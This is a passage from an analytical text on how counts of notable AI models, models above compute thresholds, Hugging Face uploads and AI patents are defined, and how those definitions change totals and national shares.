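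The correction just described would erase a fall of three models. The web page adds 14 American and Chinese models to 2025, which would bring the world total to about 109 if none of them are counted twice. The 2024 total will also have grown, but probably by less, because Epoch had already had a year longer to find that year's models.

Late entries can greatly change the AI Index's counts of notable models. The 2024 edition listed 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and the 2025 edition listed 40 and 15 for 2024. The 2026 edition lists 50 and 30 for 2025 and describes these totals as a decline from 2024. Epoch's figures for 2024 must therefore have risen above 50 and 30 by February 2026, which means that China's 2024 count at least doubled in about a year.

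A fairer comparison uses each year's models as Stanford first counted them, a few months after the year ended.

| Year of release | First counted in | United States | China | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 edition | 61 | 15 | 76 |
| 2024 | 2025 edition | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 2025 | 2026 edition | 50 | 30 | 80 |

On this comparison, model counts recovered in 2025, and China accounted for more of the recovery than the United States. But Epoch's criteria and search effort also changed between the editions, so some of China's increase may come from Epoch looking harder at Chinese developers.

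The drop from 119 to 98 is harder to attribute to missing data, because Epoch had more than a year to find the models of 2024. It may still shrink, since a small university model often becomes notable only after it has thousands of citations or a million users, whereas an expensive model from a large company qualifies on the day of release. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes a slight decrease since 2021 in notable models with known training compute, and attributes it mostly to gaps in the data, but says some of it could be real. The rising cost threshold would also lower the count, because a $2 million training run could qualify on cost alone in 2023 but probably not in 2025.

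Secrecy lowers some counts more than others. A famous model still counts as notable if its developer publishes nothing about it, because it has many users or record scores, but it is left out of any count that requires a compute figure. Epoch's totals for 2023 show how much the counts can differ under these definitions.

| What counts, for models released in 2023 | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models with their own base training run and a known compute figure | 44 | May 2025 |
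| Notable models with their own base training run | 70 | May 2025 |
| Notable models, including later versions built on the same base | 119 | February 2026 |

Some of the gap between 70 and 119 comes from the nine months between the two counts, but much of it must come from how they treat models that share a base. Epoch's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

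### Industry's share

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI. Another five were collaborations between companies and universities, two came from other organisations, and one came from academia alone.

Universities took part in more models than the counts by sector suggest. Tsinghua University in Beijing has four in Stanford's count by organisation. Epoch classes a model as a collaboration between industry and academia only if at least 30% of its authors come from each, so a model with 80 company researchers and 20 academics counts as an industry model. By contrast, a single author can be enough to add a model to a country's total.

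The criteria also favour companies. Few universities can spend millions of dollars on a training run or serve a million users. The citations that might qualify an academic model take years to accumulate, so the academic total for 2025 will probably grow a little. But industry's dominance of notable models is one of the firmer findings in these data, because even if Epoch added ten academic models and nothing else, industry would still have 83%.

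The count can also be used to measure how concentrated development is. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one producer makes everything and 1/*n* if *n* producers have equal shares. By this measure, two countries dominated notable models in 2025, but no single company did. The index is about 0.43 across the seven countries and regions in Stanford's chart, roughly what two or three equal countries would give. Across developers it is about 0.09, the same as for 11 equal developers. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together made 44% of the total. Four of the five models that put South Korea in third place came from one firm, LG AI Research.

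Openness is easier to count than capability because a model's weights are either available or not. Of the 95 models, developers offered 45 through an *API*, an interface that lets paying programmers use a model without having a copy of it. Developers withheld the training code for 80 models and released it as open source for four.

### Ecosystem Graphs

Epoch's notable models include image classifiers and game-playing systems as well as foundation models. Ecosystem Graphs, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), covers foundation models specifically. Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues explain in *Ecosystem Graphs* that each entry is an *asset*, which can be a dataset, a model or an application, and that links show which assets depend on which. If a company builds a chatbot on a model that another company trained on a public dataset, the graph has three assets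 and two links.

Each asset also has a card with details such as who built it. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), Stanford CRFM's launch article, uses the links between assets to identify *hubs*, assets on which unusually many others depend. One is The Pile, a text collection that Meta, Microsoft, Tsinghua, Yandex and others used to train models. A list of models would not show that dependence. If The Pile had a serious flaw, the graph would show which models might share it.

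The graph is a weaker source for yearly totals because people have to write and update its cards. Epoch AI's changelog for February 2024 records a new column that labelled foundation models using Stanford's graph, but Epoch's current list of fields has no such column. The 2026 AI Index also takes its model counts from Epoch and Hugging Face rather than from Stanford's own graph. Anyone using the graph for 2025 or 2026 should check the dates of its newest cards, because a low count may only mean that the editors had stopped adding cards.

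### Uploads to Hugging Face

Hugging Face comes closest to a census of open-weight models. Stanford HAI's quarterly figures add up to about 320,000 models uploaded in 2023, 750,000 in 2024 and 1.18 million in 2025. Uploads grew by 57% in 2025, while the number of notable models supposedly fell by 3%. That year, there were about 12,000 uploads for every notable model.

Most of these uploads are rarely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had 200 or more downloads. The other 55% accounted for 2.4% of all downloads, while a sample of 2,875 popular models accounted for half.

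Many of the rest are modified copies of existing models. A user can fine-tune somebody else's model on a few hundred examples, or *quantise* it (store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper machine), and upload the result as a new model. One new model from DeepSeek or Meta can lead to hundreds of such uploads. The upload count is therefore a rough indicator of how many people modify AI models, but a poor measure of how many new ones exist.

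Downloads are a better guide to what people use, but software often inflates the counts by downloading old models automatically. The program vLLM, for instance, downloads a small 2022 model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore count one download per user per day, and for many of their results they count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The one-year limit also excludes real use of older models, so it is better suited to studying new releases than total use.

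These choices change the national ranking.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% |
| Large-scale models, all years to September 2025 | Over half | A quarter |
| Hugging Face downloads, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% |

China leads in downloads because the best-known American models aren't on Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading models mainly through APIs, while DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download theirs. Users without an affiliation account for 33.8% of downloads and international or online groups for 23.8%, and neither category is assigned to a country. One online group, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of downloads, more than the United States. It repackages other developers' models, so crediting each download to the original developer would change the ranking.

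Longpre and colleagues also found that openness has declined on a site devoted to open models. Most people could still download the models, but the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Models above a compute threshold

Some laws single out models by training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Counting the models above such a threshold avoids judgements about notability, but it requires a compute figure for each model.

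For most language models the estimate is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. In a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use.

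Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European threshold, so a moderate error wouldn't matter. Other models are closer to the threshold. The table shows what happens if the true figure is half of Epoch's estimate.

| Model | Epoch's estimate (10²⁵ FLOP) | Half of it | Still above 10²⁵? |
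|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 1.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 1.05 | Barely |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 | 0.9 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 | 0.55 | No |

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from spring 2025. Nine have estimates below 2 × 10²⁵, so if every estimate were double the true value, the count would fall to 24. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. If all 22 were above it, the count would rise to 55.

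The estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, and some of the nine models fairly clearly belong on the list. Inflection AI reported 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2. But it said its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch calculates as 0.84 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch still lists Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ because it outperformed Inflection-2 and so presumably used at least as much compute.

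When developers disclose little about a model, Epoch often infers its compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 0.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing it above the 10²⁵ threshold. Another eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, and Epoch includes them because of their quality and their developers' resources.

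Inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores weakens the count of high-compute models as independent evidence. If Epoch infers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a lot of compute because it did well on benchmarks, a count that includes it doesn't separately confirm that benchmark scores are rising.

### Forecasts of model numbers

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI's earlier page *Large-Scale AI Models* mentions only a few models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none above 10²⁶. By June 2025, more than 30 models had passed 10²⁵, and xAI's Grok-3 had become the first in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶.

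In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI projected the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, would be distributed roughly as it has been since 2010, and counted the models above the compute threshold. The forecast covers only notable models and counts those that share a base model as one.

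| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment stalls after current projects | 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investors expect widespread automation | 80 | 528 |

The forecasters also expected 10 models over 10²⁶ by 2026. Epoch's list of the 33 models above 10²⁵ contains two with estimates over 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and its plausible range starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The list doesn't show that the forecast failed, because it stops in the spring of 2025 and has no estimates for eight of its models. But the developers most likely to have passed 10²⁶ have mostly stopped publishing the details needed to confirm it, so judging the forecast will also depend on Epoch's estimates.

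One input that is easier to check is the estimate of 88 notable base models for 2025, which was extrapolated from past growth. Stanford's chapter counts 95 notable models for that year, but it counts later versions separately, and OpenAI's 19 almost certainly include several built on the same base. The number of 2025 base models known in February 2026 was therefore probably below 88, although models added since then may have closed some of the gap.

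Lower thresholds have a different problem, because notable models make up a smaller share of the total. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, of which 156 were notable. A regulator who planned for only the notable models would have underestimated the total by about half. Epoch's newer list of fields has 521 models at or possibly above that level.

### What one more model can mean

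A model count gives GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 equal weight, although GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year and Inflection-2.5 was a follow-up model from a smaller company, which said it used less than half as much compute. To limit the number of similar entries, Epoch prefers the version of a model that used the most compute, but it includes other versions if they are notable themselves.

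The model count can stay nearly flat while capability rises. Stanford's total fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, while the best score on the capabilities index rose by about 12 points over roughly the same period. The count can also rise without any gain in capability, if ten companies each spend $5 million on models that match last year's best.

Shares are more reliable than totals if Epoch misses the same proportion of models in each group. For example, if it missed a fifth of the models from every country, the totals would be too low but the national shares would be correct. The late additions for 2024 suggest that Chinese models were more likely than American ones to be missing at first, which makes early estimates of China's share too low. Early estimates of industry's share are probably too high, because academic models take longer to qualify.

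### Robot foundation models

None of these counts suits robot policies well. Epoch AI's database, which covers specialised fields less completely, lists 1,801 language models and 536 vision models since 2018. Few robot policies have a million users, and most use far too little compute to qualify on cost.

That leaves record scores as the main way for a robotics model to be counted as notable. LIBERO, the saturated set of simulated tabletop tasks, has more than enough submissions to count as a recognised benchmark. A policy that raised its best score from 98.4% to 98.6% might qualify as state of the art, if Epoch's staff noticed it and considered the task of genuine interest. But a policy that folded laundry reliably in a hundred homes would qualify only if it had a suitable benchmark or Epoch's staff decided to include it.

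Compute thresholds exclude almost all robotics models. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP contains only language models and video generators. Counts from Hugging Face, by contrast, can overcount robotics models. If a laboratory trained a separate copy of one policy for each of 20 tasks and uploaded them all, the site would have 20 more robot models, each able to do only one task.

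## How an AI patent is defined and counted

A count of AI patents depends on what is counted as one unit and which inventions qualify as AI. Researchers using the same records can reach totals that differ more than tenfold if they choose different definitions.

### From first filing to grant

Suppose a company in Munich trains a neural network to control a robot's gripper and applies for a patent at the German patent office in March 2020. The date of this first filing is the *priority date*, and examiners compare the invention with what was publicly known before then. The company can keep the same priority date in other countries if it applies there within twelve months. In March 2021 it applies in the United States and China.

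Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the priority date, in this case in September 2021. Until then, outsiders can't find the invention in any database. The US office grants a patent in June 2023 and the Chinese office in February 2024. The German office has not decided by October 2026.

| Counting rule | Units | Year | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications at all three offices | 3 | 2020 and 2021 | Germany, United States, China |
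| Grants at all three offices | 2 | 2023 and 2024 | United States, China |
| Grants at the German office | 0 | None | Nobody |
| Families, by first application | 1 | 2020 | Germany |
| Granted families, by earliest grant | 1 | 2023 | United States |

A *patent family* is a group of documents that protect the same invention. Both family counts in the table record one unit, but they assign it to different countries and to dates three years apart.

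Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) explains that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assigns each patent family a year and country based on its first application. Stanford HAI instead uses the earliest grant for the AI Index. For example, the AI Index lists a sample patent for a camera-equipped headset under 2025, presumably the year it was granted, although the patent's number comes from an application published in 2023.

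Counts by filing year are especially likely to be too low for recent years, because some offices take years to publish applications. Our World in Data therefore leaves out the latest years, and the series it updated in October 2025 stops at 2020. Counts by grant year have much less of this problem, but they describe older inventions. Applicants probably filed many of the patents granted in 2024 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Grants also rise when an office hires examiners and works through its backlog, even if inventors file no more applications than before.

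Analysts can estimate the total for an incomplete year from how quickly the counts for earlier years filled up. Suppose a database usually contains 60% of a year's AI patent families after two years. If it contains 30,000 at that point, the estimate is 50,000. But if patent offices have become slower and the true share is 50%, the actual total is 60,000. A chart that combines estimated and counted years should label the estimates.

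### Simple, extended and international families

Counting patent families keeps an invention patented in three countries from being counted three times. It also reduces differences between patent offices. Applicants in some countries split an invention into several patents where one would do elsewhere, according to Roberge (2026) in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, the methods document for a US government statistical report.

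There are two common ways to define a family. A *simple family* contains documents that claim exactly the same first filings. An *extended family* contains all documents connected by at least one shared first filing, directly or through another document. Suppose the Munich company files an application for an improved gripper in Germany in December 2020, then files a US application that claims both this filing and the original German one. There are now three simple families: the original gripper, the improvement, and the US application that combines them. All three belong to one extended family.

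The AI Index counts simple patent families, using the EPO's DOCDB grouping, while Roberge counts extended families, using the EPO's INPADOC grouping. Even with the same definition of AI, the two methods would give different totals.

An *international family* has members at more than one office. The best-known type is the *triadic* family, which requires applications in the United States, Europe and Japan. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s, when those were the three largest markets. Many now use five offices, adding China and South Korea. The Munich gripper would not count as a triadic family because the company never applied in Japan.

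Applying for a patent abroad involves fees and often a translation, so applicants tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable. A count limited to inventions with applications abroad therefore leaves out many minor inventions. It also leaves out good ones whose owners want to sell only at home, which is more common where the home market is large.

Records of first filings can also be incomplete. In the United States and some other countries, an inventor can submit a cheap *provisional application* to secure a filing date and file the full application later. PATSTAT, the EPO database used by both the AI Index and Roberge, has little more than an office and a date for many of these filings. Discarding families that start with such a record would lower the totals of countries where provisional filings are common. Roberge puts the loss at about 15% of families, although his figures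 of 3 million out of 35 million give 9%. He avoids this loss by using the first full application in the family.

### Ways to recognise an AI patent

Patent application forms have no field for AI, so analysts have to identify AI patents from the documents. The simplest approach is to search by *classification code*, using either WIPO's International Patent Classification or the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). The code G06N, for example, covers computing based on particular models, including neural networks. A search by code works in any language, but it will miss a patent on an irrigation system controlled by a neural network if the patent has only farming codes. The codes also change as technology develops.

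To test how much the method matters, *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four definitions of AI to all patents that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted from 1990 to 2019.

The keyword method looks for any of about 40 terms in a patent's title, abstract, claims or description. The list comes from an earlier study and covers symbolic reasoning, learning and robotics. Keywords are easy to apply and check, but the result depends on which terms are chosen. This list includes "deep learning" but also "decision making" and "sensor network", which need not involve AI. The search also misses patents that describe a neural network using only words that are not on the list.

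The citation method counts a patent as an AI patent if it cites at least one scientific paper on AI. The citation links came from an existing database, and the researchers kept only those with a high confidence score. At that setting, 99.5% of the links are correct and about 7% of the true links are missing. The larger problem is that only 34% of US patents granted in 2019 cite any science, so the method can't find AI patents among the rest. A citation also doesn't prove that the invention uses AI, because applicants cite papers to explain how their invention differs from earlier work.

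WIPO's 2019 method for identifying AI patents combines patent classification codes with keywords. Some codes or keywords are enough on their own to identify a patent as AI, while others count only in combination. The method covers AI techniques, functions such as vision and language, and fields of application such as health.

The USPTO's method uses a trained text classifier. For each of eight components of AI, including machine learning, speech, vision, hardware, and planning and control, its developers assembled a *seed* of patents that clearly belonged, mostly by requiring several classification codes to agree that they did. They drew an *anti-seed* at random from patents unconnected to the seed. They then trained a model to distinguish the two groups using the patents' abstracts, claims and citations, and used it to label 13.2 million patents and published applications. People checked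 a small subset by hand. A classifier can recognise an AI patent that contains none of the expected words, but it's hard to say why it accepted any particular patent, and its results depend on how its developers defined AI when they chose the seed.

### Four definitions, 732,000 patents

The four methods produced samples of very different sizes.

| | Keywords | Citations | WIPO | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
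| AI patents, 1990–2019 | 54,145 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 1990–99 | 98% | 669% | 238% | 387% |
| Growth, 2000–09 | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010–19 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Share with US applicants | 62% | 75% | 65% | 72% |

Depending on the method, between 3% and 17% of all US patents granted in 2019 were AI patents. The paper gives two totals for the same keyword search, and the one in an appendix, 67,187, is 24% higher than the other.

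Together, the four methods identified about 732,000 patents, of which only 10,062 (1.37%) were in all four samples. That percentage somewhat overstates the disagreement. The keyword sample has only 54,145 patents, so at most 7.4% of the total could have been in all four samples. Of the keyword patents, 19% are in all four.

The four definitions still disagree about most patents. Their samples have about 986,000 entries for 732,000 patents, an average of 1.35 each. All four samples include 10,062 of the patents. The number in only one sample is lowest if every other patent with more than one entry has exactly two. Even then, some 498,000 patents would be in only one sample, so at least two-thirds of the patents count as AI under one definition but not the other three. For any pair of methods, the patents in both samples make up at most about 20% of the patents in either.

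The samples also contain different kinds of invention. About 17% of the patents in the citation sample come from pharmaceutical manufacturers, compared with 1% in each of the other samples. Biotechnology patents often cite research papers. Public money supported about half of the patents in the citation sample in the 2010s, but only about a fifth of those in the USPTO sample.

The samples also grew at different rates. In the 2010s, the keyword and WIPO samples grew about fourfold or more, while the other two roughly doubled. A researcher who used keywords would have reported that AI invention was taking off, while one who used the USPTO classifier could have reported that its growth was slower than in earlier decades. Hötte and colleagues warn that the keyword result may reflect a fashion for machine learning. If engineers start to call their statistical methods "machine learning", a keyword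 count rises even if they invent nothing new.

These differences seem clear over a whole decade but are less certain from year to year. Pairwise tests of annual growth rates found no statistically significant differences between the four samples. However, the tests for a single decade had little chance of detecting one because each sample had only ten yearly values.

Some findings hold under every definition. Companies own 85% to 91% of the patents, and IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the five largest owners in each sample. Ownership didn't become steadily more concentrated over the three decades. All four samples have features of a *general-purpose technology*, which improves quickly, spreads across many industries and leads to further inventions, as electricity did.

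To measure how widely AI patents spread, the researchers looked at which fields cite them. Their generality index is one minus the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of the fields' shares of citations, so it is 0 if all citations come from one field and rises as citations are spread more evenly across more fields. The keyword sample scores highest, at 0.81, and the USPTO sample lowest, at 0.73. Patents as a whole score slightly above 0.81, which the researchers consider natural because they cover every field. The index is therefore better at distinguishing the four definitions of AI patents from each other than at distinguishing AI from ordinary technology. All four AI samples exceed patents in general on another measure, the number of different fields that cite an average patent.

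Hötte and colleagues suggest keywords or the WIPO method for studying AI as a general-purpose technology, the USPTO classifier for tracking how AI spreads into other products, and citations for studying the links between science and invention. They don't name a best definition, and they caution that the classifier may overstate how widespread AI is. They mainly advise using several methods before drawing conclusions. A finding that holds under all four methods, such as IBM's high rank, is much more reliable than one that holds under only two.

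The data end before large language models became common, so the growth rates can't be extended to the 2020s. A keyword list from before ChatGPT has no term for "large language model" or "prompt", although many patents that use these terms would probably also mention neural networks or machine learning.

### The procedures of the AI Index and the OECD

Stanford HAI combines keywords and codes, as WIPO does, but covers patents from around the world. Its staff start with the families in PATSTAT with a patent granted since 2010. They translate foreign-language titles and abstracts into English with software, including Google Translate and a Meta model. Another program removes common words and reduces the rest to their basic forms, so that "networks" and "network" match. The staff then search the text for terms from an AI dictionary.

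They built the dictionary by generating terms with AI models, then adding more from published lists and from a program that finds words used in similar contexts. They checked the result by hand and with two other language-processing tools to reduce false matches. Separately, they compiled a list of codes associated with AI and collected the patents that have them. The final dataset combines the patents found with the dictionary and those found with the codes.

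Judging by Stanford's description of the method, the merged list includes any patent that either the codes or the keywords identify. Suppose the codes identify 80 patents, the keywords identify 70, and 50 are in both groups. The merged list would have 100 patents, while requiring both would leave 50. The merged list misses fewer AI patents, but it also includes every false match from either search. The description gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how many of the patents have little to do with AI.

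Translation is a particular concern because about three-quarters of the AI patents granted in 2024 are Chinese. If a translation program turns an ordinary Chinese term for automatic control into "intelligent control", and that phrase is in the dictionary, thousands of patents could match by mistake. Other translation errors could hide Chinese AI patents. The codes don't depend on translation, so comparing the national shares from codes alone with those from keywords alone would be a useful check.

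The AI Index searches only patents' titles and abstracts, whereas the keyword method in Hötte and colleagues' study searches the whole text. The narrower search excludes patents that mention machine learning once in a long description of possible uses. It also excludes some patents in which AI is important but the abstract describes only the product.

The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) presents a newer method that also combines CPC codes with a list of AI terms. The researchers reviewed existing definitions, including those of WIPO and the USPTO, expanded the keywords to cover new fields such as generative AI, and had experts check the result. The method is semi-automated, and the OECD designed it so that analysts can easily add new terms and codes.

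Regular updates keep the definition current but make trends harder to interpret. If a new edition adds generative AI terms and the count for 2024 rises by 15%, part of the rise may come from the added terms. Applying the new list to every earlier year removes the break in the series, but some bias remains because a list written in 2025 will match 2025 vocabulary better than 2010 vocabulary.

The OECD's earlier approach relied more on scientific papers. Its researchers extracted keywords from papers that the Scopus database classes as AI, then refined them with text analysis and help from experts, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2020). AI made up more than 2.3% of families in the five-office count in 2017, according to the institute's *Discussion Papers* page. Hötte and colleagues' lowest estimate for 2019 was higher, at 3%. But the two studies counted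 different units at different offices, so the gap can't be attributed solely to two years of growth or to the definition of AI.

### Which country gets the patent

An invention can be assigned to a country by where its inventors live, where the company that owns it is based, where the owner first applied for a patent, or which office granted it. The AI Index uses the office that granted the earliest patent. It therefore counts the Munich gripper as an American invention, since the US office granted a patent first.

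Suppose Americans make 40 AI inventions, Chinese inventors make 40 and Germans make 20. The owners of six of the German inventions file their first patent application in the United States. Later, the US office is the first to grant patents on 12 of the German inventions and two of the Chinese ones. The Chinese office is the first to grant patents on three of the German inventions and two of the American ones.

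| Share of 100 inventions | By inventor | By first application | By earliest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| China | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Germany | 20% | 14% | 5% |

Germany's share is three-quarters smaller in the last column, although the inventions and inventors are the same. Under this rule, countries whose companies depend on foreign markets lose the most share, while those with large markets and fast patent offices gain. If the Chinese office began granting patents a year sooner, China's share would rise without any additional inventions.

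Hötte and colleagues' results roughly indicate what share of a national office's AI patents are for foreign inventions. In their samples, between 25% and 38% of AI patents have applicants from outside the United States. The AI Index would credit only some of these to the United States, because others were granted first in the applicant's home country.

Our World in Data points out that CSET's rule has a similar limitation, since many inventors outside the United States file patent applications there. Where people apply for AI patents is a reasonable guide to where they expect to sell or defend their products, but a weaker one to where the research took place.

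Roberge tries to locate patents by where their inventors live. If a record doesn't contain this, he looks for it in other members of the patent family. If no member has it, he uses the applicant's country or, as a last resort, the country of the patent office. He accepts that this will assign some patents to the wrong country but considers it accurate enough for large totals. The method also avoids much of the *home advantage* in data from a single office. In US office data, for example, American and Canadian inventors look more productive than European and Asian ones.

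Missing Indian records affect the two counting methods differently. According to Roberge, the Indian office's data in PATSTAT are mostly incomplete. His procedure can still credit India with an Indian invention that has a US patent, because the US record gives the inventors' country. The AI Index rule would count the same invention as American if its Indian grant were missing. If an invention had only an Indian patent and that record were missing, neither method would count it. Indian residents filed 55% of the applications at their national office in 2023, up from 37% in 2019, so the undercount may grow.

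One of the AI Index's patent charts lists the European Patent Office (EPO) separately from Germany and France. A German company that gets its first grant from the EPO therefore adds nothing to Germany's count, though the grant may still count towards Europe's. The same chart has an entry for WIPO, although Stanford says the chart is based on granted patents. WIPO publishes international applications but doesn't grant patents, so at least a few records probably have the wrong status or office.

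### Robotics patents and their overlap with AI

Analysts identify robotics patents with the same tools. The international classification has a code for manipulators, B25J, which covers robot arms and grippers. The old US system had separate classes for AI (706) and robots (901). These codes classify machines by what they are built to do, so a patent for a stronger gearbox in a robot's elbow can count as a robotics patent even if it involves no software.

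Keyword searches capture a different set of patents. The robotics part of Hötte and colleagues' list includes obvious terms such as "robot" and "humanoid robotics", but also "computer vision" and "sensor network". A patent for sorting holiday photographs could match "computer vision" without involving robots. A search for "robot" in the title and abstract would miss a patent on robot-control software if the company described it as a method for training an "agent".

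How far robotics patents overlap with AI patents depends on how AI patents are defined. The keyword definition counts every patent that contains the word "robot", so it includes a patent for a robot gearbox as well as one for a gripper that learns from demonstrations. A rule that requires a learning technique would include only the gripper.

Much of what the keyword method adds is evidently industrial machinery. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of factory robots, is among the four largest owners in the keyword sample, with about 2% of the company-owned patents, roughly the same as Microsoft and Google. It isn't in the top ten in any of the other three samples. About 31% of the keyword patents fall into the CPC section that includes manipulators and many other industrial machines, compared with 11% of the WIPO sample and 4% of the USPTO sample.

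Broad keyword lists are only one reason robotics appears in AI patent statistics. *What technologies are at the core of AI?* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2023) selected a "core" group from AI-related patents protected in the United States from 2000 to 2018. Robotics was consistently one of the main technologies in that group, alongside image recognition and general AI. Core AI patents in general tended to encourage invention across AI, but robotics patents seemed increasingly to lead to further developments in robotics itself. A rise in robotics patents could therefore increase the total number of AI patents without much effect on the rest of the field.

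An analyst counting AI and robotics patents together has to decide how to count those that belong to both fields. If an office grants 1,000 AI patents and 400 robotics patents, and 150 patents are in both groups, the correct total is 1,250, but adding the two published series would give 1,400. If the AI definition includes the word "robot", most of the 400 robotics patents may already be among the 1,000 AI patents, and the correct total could be close to 1,000.

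## What AI patent statistics show

Stanford HAI counted 3,866 AI patents granted in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024. That is a 34-fold increase, or about 29% a year on average, although the rise from 2023 to 2024 was only 8.2%. Stanford HAI counts one patent per family and credits it to the office that granted it first.

### Totals and national shares

China's office accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2024 total.

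| Region | AI patents granted in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97,990 | 74.2% |
| United States | 15,920 | 12.1% |
| Europe | 3,890 | 3.0% |
| India | 530 | 0.4% |
| Rest of the world | 13,660 | 10.3% |

Stanford HAI gives the American total as 15,920 in its chart but 15,290 in its text. Only the chart's number fits the published share of 12.1%, so the text probably has two digits swapped. The regional numbers also add up to about 870 more than the world total, perhaps because a few patent families count towards two regions.

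The text also misstates South Korea's patent rate as 14.3%, but the chart shows 14.3 patents per 100,000 people, ahead of Luxembourg (12.3), China (7.0) and the United States (4.7). Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so it ranked ahead of China with only about 80 patents.

China took the lead after 2015, when the US share peaked at 42.8% and China's was still much smaller. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI patenting, links Stanford's data to company records and covers all grants from 2010 to 2023. It counts 220,463 patents for applicants in China (about 53% of the total), 80,371 for the United States (about 19%), 38,054 for South Korea, 36,436 for Japan and 16,689 for the European Union. These shares differ from the 2024 shares partly because they include earlier years and partly because the study locates patents by applicant instead of by office.

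Counting patents by applicant also gives some odd results. The Cayman Islands have 1,753 AI patents, more than Israel or Sweden, because companies incorporate there for tax reasons. Ireland has 1,186, of which 616 belong to the consultancy Accenture.

### Generative AI and robotics

In its first report on generative AI patents, published in 2024, WIPO counted about 54,000 patent families from 2014 to 2023. Inventors in China accounted for about 38,000 of them and inventors in the United States for about 6,300. The 2026 update extends the data to 2025. WIPO reports tens of thousands of new families in 2024 and 2025 and says growth has become even faster. It also reports early patents on AI agents, with Alphabet and Nvidia among the first applicants.

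The faster growth in WIPO's count is consistent with the slower growth in Stanford's, because WIPO counts published applications while Stanford counts grants, many of them for inventions from before the boom in generative AI. If examiners approve recent applications at the usual rate, Stanford's count should rise again in a few years.

The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* finds that AI's share of all patent activity rose significantly over time, although new vocabulary could explain part of the growth in any narrow category. Algorithms, artificial intelligence, neural networks and machine learning were the four most frequent technology terms in both 2014 and 2023, while chatbots and deep learning rose in the ranking.

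In Vivarelli's analysis of US patents, which treats robotics and AI as one general-purpose technology, the United States still leads, but its lead over South Korea, China and, more recently, India has shrunk. Calvino and colleagues found that robotics patents increasingly lead to further work within robotics, which suggests that the two fields are more separate than Vivarelli's analysis assumes. A combined patent count can also rise while robotics stands still, because AI software produces many more patents.

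AI patents held by carmakers and their suppliers give a rough view of one part of robotics, self-driving cars. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that these companies make up 5.2% of the manufacturing firms with AI patents but hold 16% of those firms' AI patents, which it attributes to autonomous driving. Patent counts don't measure how well the cars drive, and some of the patents may concern the production line instead of the car.

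### Subsidies, targets and patent law

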